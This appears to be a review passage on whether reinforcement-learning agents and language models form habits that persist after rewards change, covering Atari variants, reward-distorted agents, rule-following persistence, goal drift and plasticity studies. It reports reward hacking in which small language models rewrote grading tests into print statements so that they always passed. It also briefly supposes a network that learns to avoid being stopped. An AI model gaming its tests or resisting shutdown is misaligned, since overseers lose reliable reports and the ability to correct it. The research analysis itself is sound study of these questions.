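Networks often perform badly when a familiar task changes, and this can look like rigid habit. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on easier versions of familiar Atari games. They stopped all the cars in a road-crossing game, and in Pong they made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent.

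Several kinds of agent were tested on 17 games and about 30 variations, after 200 million frames of training on the originals. Every kind scored substantially worse on the variations overall. Scores fell the least, by about 20%, for agents called SCoBots, which receive information about objects instead of raw images. An agent called IMPALA still scored above human experts on average.

In a separate study, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a variation. People adapted far better than the agents. Earlier research had found that Pong agents use the opponent's position to locate the ball, which explains why they can play worse when the opponent stands still.

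The result concerns behaviour, and poor generalization is the best explanation for it. The points kept their value throughout, so the result can't show that an agent ignores devaluation. The drop could come from a link between a familiar image and a response, just as rats' habits weaken in a new chamber. It could also come from a cached value tied to the wrong part of the image, or from a plan based on a bad prediction. All the agents had the same amount of training, so the study can't show whether more practice makes them more rigid.

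### Behaviour after the reward changes

Other experiments change the reward and keep training the agent. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distorted agents' rewards to imitate seven psychological disorders, then removed the distortions. To imitate addiction, Prasad added a tile that repeatedly gave a bonus. With the largest bonus, agents spent about 76% of their time on the tile and stopped pursuing the goal. To imitate trauma, Prasad put a shock on the short route to the goal, and agents learned to take a long detour.

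The agents' attraction to the bonus tile faded once the bonus was gone, but they kept avoiding the shock tile after the shock was gone. They stopped only when Prasad gradually exposed them to the situation they were avoiding.

The likely reason is that the two groups of agents got different information. An agent that stands on the bonus tile learns that the tile no longer gives a reward, while the goal still does. An agent that takes the detour never steps on the shock tile, so it can't learn that the shock has ended. It may keep taking the detour because of a habit, a learned value or an outdated belief, and this experiment can't distinguish between them.

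A similar problem could arise with a network that learned to avoid being stopped. If being stopped no longer reduced its reward, the network could learn this only by being stopped. An experimenter who only made this change might see the avoidance persist and wrongly call it a habit.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) studied whether small networks keep following a rule after doing so stops earning reward. The networks chose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For 20,000 rounds, rewards depended on simulated human judgments, which in some situations always favoured the rule. For the next 3,000 rounds, only completing the task earned reward.

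Some of the networks learned to predict which choice would earn reward and acted on that prediction. Among those that trained only on the newest example, choices broke the rule more than 97% of the time after about 3.5 new examples of each situation. In a network that also kept training on its whole history, choices broke the rule only 12% of the time after 21 examples.

A simple counting rule predicts nearly the same persistence. If n past examples favoured the rule and k new ones favour the task, a learner that starts out undecided chooses the task with probability:

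(k + 1) / (n + k + 2)

The networks had seen each situation about 139 times before the change (n = 139). After 21 contrary examples (k = 21), the learner's probability of breaking the rule is 22/162, or about 14%. It needs about 139 contrary examples before it breaks the rule half the time. However, because it could break the rule at each example, it has an even chance of doing so at least once within √(2n ln 2), or about 14, examples.

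The network's training data still included the old rewards, so it was averaging old evidence with new. Its persistent behaviour therefore doesn't show that it kept following the rule without reward. Keeping old rewards in the training data also prevented DreamerV2 from learning that an exit had lost its value.

Brennan and colleagues also trained networks with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. Given only new examples, a network switched entirely to the task after about ten examples of each situation, but it kept following the rule when given its full history. An alternative had begun to earn reward in this experiment, so it doesn't test whether a policy changes when nothing earns reward.

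### Reward hacking that comes back

Reward hacking means earning reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models the chance to rewrite the tests that graded their code. A program that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned 3 more. The experimenters never told the models to change the tests.

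Many early attempts rewrote the tests anyway, but the new tests still checked the code, which failed them. After about 10 training steps, the models mostly switched to solving the problems properly. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements so that the tests always passed. Both models showed this pattern in all five training runs, which used different random seeds.

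The later rewriting differs from an extinguished response that comes back, because the early rewriting had earned little reward and so there was no successful routine to extinguish. The later rewriting also used a different method, which training then rewarded heavily.

The return to hacking depended on how much reward honest work brought. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama 3.2 still went back to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models returned to hacking sooner. These results are evidence that behaviour follows the available rewards, and they don't show a habit that ignores those rewards.

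Wu and Tang also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that corresponds to taking shortcuts. It separated hacking attempts from other attempts very well and grew stronger as hacking spread. But a model can represent an action as a shortcut without valuing it, so this measure doesn't distinguish a habit from a learned value. A better test would be to let hacking become well established, tell the model that rewritten tests no longer count, and then check whether it still rewrites them when it gets no feedback.

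### Useless keys and leftover goals

Language models already have tendencies from earlier training, which makes persistence harder to interpret. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent moved through a grid to reach a goal. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but it also picked up the key in 17% of the runs where the key had no use.

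The experimenters then gave the agent two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. It picked up the key 67.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. The agent may have learned to value keys, formed a habit of collecting them, or guessed that a spare key might help, but this result doesn't show which. Picking up the key didn't make the route any longer, so even a careful planner might take it.

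*Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, asked models to state their goals after their assigned goal changed. When a stated goal had drifted from the assigned one, it was almost always a mixture of goals, such as a portfolio with both high profits and low emissions. Drift in stated goals generally accompanied drift in behavior.

The old goal was still in the models' input, so training may not have entrenched anything. Schulz and Scheuber recommend checking in a fresh conversation, where only a tendency stored in the weights would remain.

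### Training history and later learning

Training may also change how quickly a network learns from new rewards. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) tested this with pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The design comes from experiments in which one dog could end an electric shock while its partner received the same shocks no matter what it did.

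The copies played a game in which they answered A or B twice. For one copy in each pair, answering B and then A earned a reward 90% of the time, and any other sequence earned one 10% of the time. Its partner received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new game. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by 4.02 percentage points more than their partners, and they improved more in all eight pairs.

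Copies that received no rewards in the first game later learned about as fast as the partners. Having control therefore seems to have helped, and lacking it did little harm. But the copies with control had also practised different answers, which could explain much of the benefit.

A second experiment removed that difference. Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, so both copies trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. For one copy, the rewards always came after the same pair of answers, and for the other they followed no rule. Across 16 pairs of copies, those with consistent rewards gained 8.67 points more than the others when they learned a new task.

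This result measures the speed of later learning and doesn't show whether old behaviour survives. A network that learns faster might drop an old heuristic sooner, but it might also pick up a new one sooner. Schulz came closest to testing the first possibility by rewarding the reverse of the practised answers. In a replication with eight newly trained starting models, the advantage on this test was only 0.61 points, and the true advantage could easily be zero. All the copies had practised the reversed answer in another game, so even this comparison provides little evidence about giving up an old rule.

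The experiments show why a devaluation test needs step 5. On two of the sequences in the new game, copies with control started behind their partners but learned faster. So two networks may press equally often while learning is off, then change at very different speeds once it resumes.

Language models first learn to predict text in a long stage called pretraining, and can then be fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. Springer and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that extending pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They traced this to weights that had become more sensitive to change.

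The overtrained models lost existing abilities too easily when their weights changed. This points to something different from the habits of overtrained rats, which are hard to shift. The study measured performance and did not test whether a model kept pursuing an outcome that had lost its value.

### Two experiments proposed in November 2026

Brennan and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with an open-weight language model. The model would do tasks that sometimes conflict with a rule of conduct. Human judges would decide the rewards in one phase, and only completing the task would earn reward in the other. Some copies of the model would go through the phases in the opposite order, and phase lengths would vary.

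Some copies of the model would keep training on examples from their whole history, while others would train only on new examples. The researchers would count how many task-only examples the model sees before it first breaks the rule, and how many before it usually does. They would also raise the reward for a task above any in training to see whether a large enough reward makes the model break the rule.

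The counting rule predicts that, for copies that rehearse everything, four times as much early training should make a full reversal take four times as long but only double the time to the first violation. If language models followed this pattern, a long period without violations would be weaker evidence of durability than it seems.

The proposal would be a good test of whether longer training makes behavior more durable. It couldn't distinguish a habit from a learned value, because the model would keep learning from new rewards throughout. To distinguish them, the researchers could freeze some copies of the model after the phase with human judges, tell those copies that the judges' approval no longer counts, and test them without feedback.

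Schulz and Scheuber designed their devaluation test to answer a different question: why does an agent keep responding for an outcome that has lost its worth? A strong habit may override what it knows, or it may have only a weak record of which response produces which outcome. Researchers have offered both explanations for compulsive behaviour in people. The explanations make different predictions for a network:

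| | Strong habit | Weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief and extended training** | Only the extended training makes the agent ignore devaluation. | The agent ignores devaluation about equally after either. |
| **Knowledge of what each response earns** | Intact | Impaired |
| **Silencing the link from cue to response** | The agent becomes sensitive to devaluation. | The agent still ignores devaluation. |

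A language model's training text includes descriptions of habits, so the model might produce the pattern in the first two rows by imitating those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore ask models from other developers to predict the results in advance. If those models predicted the pattern, finding it wouldn't show that the training had created a habit.

They would also test a copy that had read a description of the training but hadn't gone through it. If that copy behaved the same way, the description alone could explain the result. They found that none of 43 existing studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or created similar states in them had ruled out this kind of imitation.

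Silencing part of the network gives the strongest evidence because it changes only the mechanism and leaves the input the same, but the experimenter has to know which part carries the habit. The habitual part is identifiable in the network that Han, Li and colleagues (2023) built for a simulated robot in *Habits and goals in synergy*. One signal produces habitual actions without using a goal, another depends on the goal, and both feed the same policy. An ordinary language model may not develop such a clear division in training, and without one the comparison in the table's last row would be impossible.
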